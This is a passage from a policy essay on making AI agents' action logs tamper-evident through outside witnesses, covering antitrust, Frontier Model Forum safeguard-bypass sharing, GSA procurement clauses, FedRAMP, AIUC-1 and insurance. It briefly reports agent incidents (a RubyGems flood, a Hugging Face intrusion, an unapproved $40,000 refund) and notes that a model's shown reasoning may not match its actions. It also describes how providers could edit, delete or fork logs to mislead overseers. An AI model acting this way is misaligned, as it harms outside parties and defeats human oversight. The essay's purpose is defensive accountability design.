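In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that a trade association whose members included its competitors had twice refused its heater a seal of approval, using tests that weren't objective. It also alleged that gas companies then refused to supply gas for heaters without the seal. The US Supreme Court ruled that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the Sherman Act. A new AI company could make much the same complaint if a payment network accepted only agents with cosigned logs and the established AI companies together refused to cosign its log.

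AI Central argues that a company that helps set a shared safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it. Witnessing leaves less room for abuse because a witness checks a proof and doesn't judge whether an agent is safe, though there is still discretion in deciding whose log goes on the list.

Established providers therefore shouldn't control that list. The Witness Network's requirements are a good model, since almost any company can supply a key, a rate and a contact address. Whoever maintains the list should explain any refusal in writing and let someone outside the industry review it. A few neutral witnesses that accept every valid log would also protect newcomers, if they were enough to form a quorum without the newcomers' rivals.

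### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange safety information without a special exemption. They are the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement they signed in March 2025, after about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers.

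The agreement is voluntary and limits what members can share to three categories:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

It also limits what recipients can do with the information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A member that learned of a flaw in a rival's model could use that information to check its own model, but not to win over the rival's customers.

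*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged information in all three categories covered by their agreement, including collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. The Forum credits its legal and technical arrangements with "ensuring antitrust compliance" but doesn't explain how they work. No outsider has confirmed how much the companies share, but the agreement at least shows that their lawyers can approve regular exchanges between direct competitors.

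The Forum also makes the liability argument from the companies' side, warning that sharing declines quickly when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage, and that companies will share less if taking part obliges them to report to regulators. The warning is plausible, but the Forum's members would benefit from legal protection.

A cosigning agreement could copy the Forum's limits almost word for word. Members could exchange only checkpoints, proofs and cosignatures, could use them only to check logs, and could not record how fast a rival's log grows. The agreement would need a different membership rule, however. The Forum restricted sharing to its own members at first and plans to try it with other AI companies. That caution makes sense for methods of defeating a model's safeguards, but a checkpoint contains nothing dangerous, so a witnessing scheme would not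 need to exclude anyone for that reason.

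## Procurement, certification and insurance

A customer can demand cosigned logs in an ordinary contract, without waiting for a new law or an antitrust exemption, and can withhold payment if the provider doesn't supply them. Governments are the most promising customers for this because they buy from many AI companies on the same terms, so one clause could bind several rivals at once.

### From a clause to a payment

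Suppose a city hires a provider's agent to answer residents' emails and book building inspections. The contract requires a log of the agent's actions, with a cosigned checkpoint every ten minutes.

1. The city attaches a trust policy to the contract, naming the witnesses it accepts and the quorum.
2. The provider logs each action and collects cosignatures through the month.
3. The provider sends the month's checkpoints and consistency proofs with its invoice. A 30-day month has 4,320 checkpoints, and the city's software checks them all.
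4. The city picks some emails and bookings from its own records and asks the provider to prove that each is in the log.
5. If everything checks out, the city pays. If cosignatures are missing, it holds back part of the fee until the provider supplies or explains them. If two checkpoints conflict, it stops using the agent.

The fourth step is there because witnesses can't tell whether a log is complete. If the provider left out 5% of the agent's actions, a random sample of 60 would catch at least one omission about 95% of the time. If it left out 1%, the city would need to sample about 300 for the same chance. The city can only sample actions that touched systems it has records for, so this check could miss actions the agent took on someone else's server.

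### What US federal buyers ask for

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, has a new contract clause for large language models. It took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies when the model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists agentic systems among the products covered.

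MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause requires a system that works in several steps to give the agency a summary of the steps it records and an audit trail that the agency's own software can fetch. Neither MeriTalk nor the law firms that have analysed the clause mention tamper evidence or an outside witness. The first public draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), included neither.

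GSA's position on logs weakened between the March draft and the final clause. The draft's definition of government data included "metadata, logs", so the government would have owned them. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the final clause excludes metadata and logs from the model's "Data Outputs". An agency can still get the audit trail, but it no longer seems to own it automatically.

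The other steps between a contract clause and payment are already in place. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that contractors must pass the requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data. They can use signed statements, audit reports or certificates to show that they chose those subcontractors carefully. They must report a material violation within 72 hours and preserve evidence for 90 days after an incident. That preservation period is short, since a 90-day rule covering the RubyGems flood in May would have expired in August, a month before the Nightingale Collective published its accusation.

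The agency's remedies are strong as written. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government can test a model itself and suspend its use at any time. If it ends an order because of the contractor's failings, it can recover the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. An agency could add a witnessing requirement and enforce it with these existing remedies.

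It would also have to deal with the clause's new definition of "Government Usage Context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that support a material inference about the government's nonpublic activities or workloads. A log's size, sent to a rival every ten minutes, could easily be such a record. If an agency's log grew ten times faster one night, the competitor running the witness would know that something was happening at the agency. The private trees described earlier would hide this, and a careful contracting officer should insist on them.

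### Public buyers in Europe and Britain

The EU has voluntary model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, which were updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to build in automatic logging, much as Article 12 of the AI Act does, and gives the buyer a right to audit, but the clauses don't call for a witness. Britain's 2025 procurement note on AI doesn't call for one either. It suggests that buyers ask bidders whether they used AI to write their tender or will use it to deliver the service.

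*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the European Commission discussion site Futurium, explains that such terms don't answer an outsider's question about a log: "can I believe this one without believing you". A right to audit helps, but the auditor may still be reading records that the supplier has had months to edit.

### FedRAMP as a precedent

FedRAMP, the US approval scheme for government cloud services, shows that a buyer can get an industry to accept outside security testing without a new law. The White House budget office created it by memo in 2011 and told agencies to use it. Congress put it into statute only in 2022. A cloud company hires an accredited assessor to test its security controls, and after one agency approves the service, others can reuse that approval.

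Agencies were slow to adopt FedRAMP at first, but its use later grew considerably. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 24 large agencies had 390 FedRAMP authorisations in June 2017 and 926 two years later. By April 2023 the number had grown by about 60% more. But in 2019, eight years after the memo, 15 of the 24 agencies said they didn't always use FedRAMP. One of them was using 90 cloud services that hadn't gone through it.

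Agencies and cloud companies reported FedRAMP costs to GAO that ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they counted different things. Delay was another common complaint. In 2025 GSA said the wait for FedRAMP's final review had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks.

A witnessing requirement should be much cheaper than FedRAMP, because a buyer's software can check a cosignature in microseconds, while a FedRAMP assessor has to examine hundreds of controls. Agencies' history of ignoring their own rule is more worrying. Chrome automatically rejects an unlogged certificate, but an official who needs a chatbot in a hurry can usually get around a requirement in a memo. Agencies would be more likely to follow a witnessing requirement if their payment software checked for cosignatures.

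FedRAMP also shows that even a demanding buyer may not require a witness. At its highest security level, providers must protect their audit records cryptographically, but no outside party has to sign them. A provider that holds the keys could still replace the records.

### What AIUC-1 requires

Few private companies have staff comparable to GSA's, so they tend to rely on certificates. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for them. Audit firms such as Schellman do the assessments. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, announced in February 2026 that it had obtained the certification and, with it, insurance for its voice agents.

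The standard's requirement on logs is E015, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* in April 2026. It is mandatory, and the company has to show every 12 months that it complies. It has three parts:

| Part | What the company does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| E015.1 | Records inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata | Core: "should include" |
| E015.2 | Sets retention periods, access controls and data cleaning | Core: "should include" |
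| E015.3 | Makes logs "tamper-evident and independently verifiable" | Supplemental: "may include" |

So a company can be certified without tamper-evident logs. Even a company that chooses to do E015.3 doesn't need a witness, because it can offer a screenshot of write-once storage settings, hashed log entries, or the features of an outside logging service. A screenshot shows how the storage was configured that day, while a witness that signs every ten minutes would check the log 52,560 times before the next yearly review.

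Still, the wording of E015.3 is close to what a witnessing rule would need. It covers gaps and omissions as well as edits, so it goes further than anything in GSA's drafts. If AIUC changed its "may" to "should" and added cosignatures to the list of acceptable evidence, every certified company would have to respond within a year.

### Why an insurer might want a witness

Insurers have a reason to care about altered logs, even if customers don't. Suppose a policy covers an agent's mistaken refunds only if a person approved every refund above $500, and the agent sends $40,000 to a fraudster without approval. The provider then has a reason to add an approval to its log so that the insurer covers the loss, and the customer who lost the money has no reason to object. If witnesses had cosigned the log before the claim, the insurer could see that the approval wasn't there when they signed.

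Good records also make claims cheaper to investigate. Reading the roughly 17,600 actions from the Hugging Face intrusion at one a minute would take a person about twelve days without sleep.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, suggests which records an insurer finds useful. These include tool calls and their results, the permissions an agent used, human approvals and overrides, and the outcomes of the agent's actions. AIUC prefers these records to a transcript of the model's reasoning, because the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took. It adds that keeping such transcripts can create problems with privacy and legal privilege. Not keeping them would also leave an opposing lawyer with less to quote. The Singapore Consensus report gives nearly the opposite advice, which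 is to log rejected plans.

The list doesn't include cosignatures. AIUC recommends considering outside assessors when an agent has substantial autonomy or affects critical operations, or when a firm can't judge the system independently. These assessors, like the auditors in the White House accord, would still need a witness to rule out later edits.

A liability insurer also has mixed interests, because it pays when a victim wins in court and an accurate log sometimes helps the victim win. It might therefore want the log for its own use but hope that nobody else asks for it. If insurers do demand witnesses, the most likely reason is that reliable records would let them charge careless providers more.

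### Halo-record and the evidence of demand

Brian Kuan, who wrote the logging program halo-record, told Help Net Security that AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logging and that insurers are starting to ask about it. The April text of E015 contradicts the first claim, unless AIUC has tightened the requirement since. Kuan named no insurer, and both claims help his planned witness business.

His technical argument for a witness is sound. Like Nguyen and Husain's design, Halo-record links its records by hash, so a vendor could delete the latest ones without breaking the chain. If an outside witness regularly stored the number of records and the latest hash, a customer could notice the deletion.

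This is a weaker service than the witnessing described so far. A chain like this has no short consistency proof, so a witness that receives only two numbers can't check that the newer log extends the older one. The witness only stores what it is given, and a customer has to check this later using the whole file. A vendor could also keep two chains and register each as a separate log, unless its customers make sure they are all looking at the same entry.

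Kuan compares a vendor's own logs with SOC 2, a widely used report on a company's security controls that must come from an independent accounting firm. The comparison is fair and may be the best evidence that his market could exist. Software companies pay for SOC 2 reports because their customers' security teams ask for them, and those teams could also ask about witnesses.

There is little sign that buyers have demanded log witnesses, such as contracts that name a witness or customers who rejected a vendor for lacking one. GSA has just spent most of a year rewriting its AI terms, apparently without asking for a witness, and AIUC-1 treats tamper evidence as optional. Kuan's claim that such a log "closes deals" is a sales pitch for now, though it may well prove true later.

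### Where buyers' power runs out

If customers do start asking about witnesses, many will probably settle for too little. A customer might ask in a security questionnaire whether an outside party verifies the vendor's log, and the vendor could truthfully answer yes after hiring one witness. That witness could then work with the vendor to show two customers different histories, and it would risk losing its client if it objected. FedRAMP and SOC 2 have the same weakness because the company under review picks and pays its assessor, though accreditation limits the damage. For witnesses, the simplest protection is for the buyer to list the ones it will accept.

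Large providers can refuse terms they dislike. In early 2026, federal agencies were told to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over the Pentagon's terms, which Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls a "very public breakup". The dispute, which did not involve logs, shows that a big AI company may give up government business over a contract. A small buyer, such as a town council or a dentist's office, has to accept the provider's standard terms or do without.

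Even GSA made concessions on its AI clause. Its March draft banned foreign AI components entirely. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes how the June version replaced the ban with a set of criteria. GSA narrowed the clause again after more than 75 comments over the summer, but kept the rule that it overrides vendors' own terms. A witnessing requirement would go through the same bargaining, which could weaken "at least seven independent witnesses" to "commercially reasonable verification".

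The people an agent harms may not be customers. RubyGems hadn't hired OpenAI's agents, and the intrusion at Hugging Face came from an internal test that no customer's contract would have covered. A buyer can partly fix this by requiring the supplier, as a condition of purchase, to log everything its agents do on outside systems, for whatever purpose. The contract can also give outsiders a right to see the records that concern them. But the buyer pays for these terms, at least through a higher price, and most of the benefit goes to outsiders.

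Shared platforms have a better reason to protect everyone. Reid and colleagues use the term "federated governance" for an arrangement in which several organisations deploy agents in one environment under agreed rules. No member controls the whole environment, and any member can be harmed by another's agent. The operator of such a marketplace could include witnessing in the terms of membership, and the likely victims would have a say in those terms.

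### A clause that would produce mutual witnessing

A clause that only requires cosignatures would send every supplier to the neutral volunteers, and no rival would ever sign anything. To get mutual witnessing, the buyer has to require suppliers to sign as well. A government buying from several AI companies could use terms like these:

1. You will keep a transparency log of every action your agents take on systems you don't own, including during your own tests.
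2. Every ten minutes, you will get cosignatures from at least three of the four witnesses we assign you. Three will be neutral, and one will belong to another of our AI suppliers. None will belong to you, and no two will have the same owner.
3. You will run a witness and cosign the logs of the suppliers we assign to you. It will be available 99% of the time each month, and it will sign any refusal.
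4. You will send checkpoints in a form that hides how busy your agents are. You will use other suppliers' checkpoints only to check their logs.
5. With each invoice, you will send us the month's checkpoints, signed by all four witnesses by the end of the month. We may ask you to prove that up to 300 actions of our choice are in the log.
6. If cosignatures are missing, we will hold back a tenth of the invoice until you supply them or show that the witnesses were at fault. Your agents may keep working in the meantime.
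7. If you sign two conflicting checkpoints, we may suspend your service and end the contract.
8. Anyone whose system your agents have used may ask you for the records of what they did there, with proof that the records are in the log.

With a quorum of three out of four, two colluding witnesses could help a supplier show different histories to two parties. Under the fifth term, every honest witness must sign the version the buyer sees, so the supplier would need three colluding witnesses to show anyone else a different history. At least two of those three would have to be neutral. The buyer would assign the rivals by lot, as in the scheme for a regulator.

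GSA can already introduce such terms to many vendors at once. It has standing contracts with them and is adding the new LLM clause through what MeriTalk calls mass modifications. In the earlier example, each of the two providers stayed out because the other might stay out too. If both receive the same amendment in the same week, neither has to go first. They also wouldn't need to negotiate with each other, which should make the arrangement easier to defend under competition law than an agreement between rivals.
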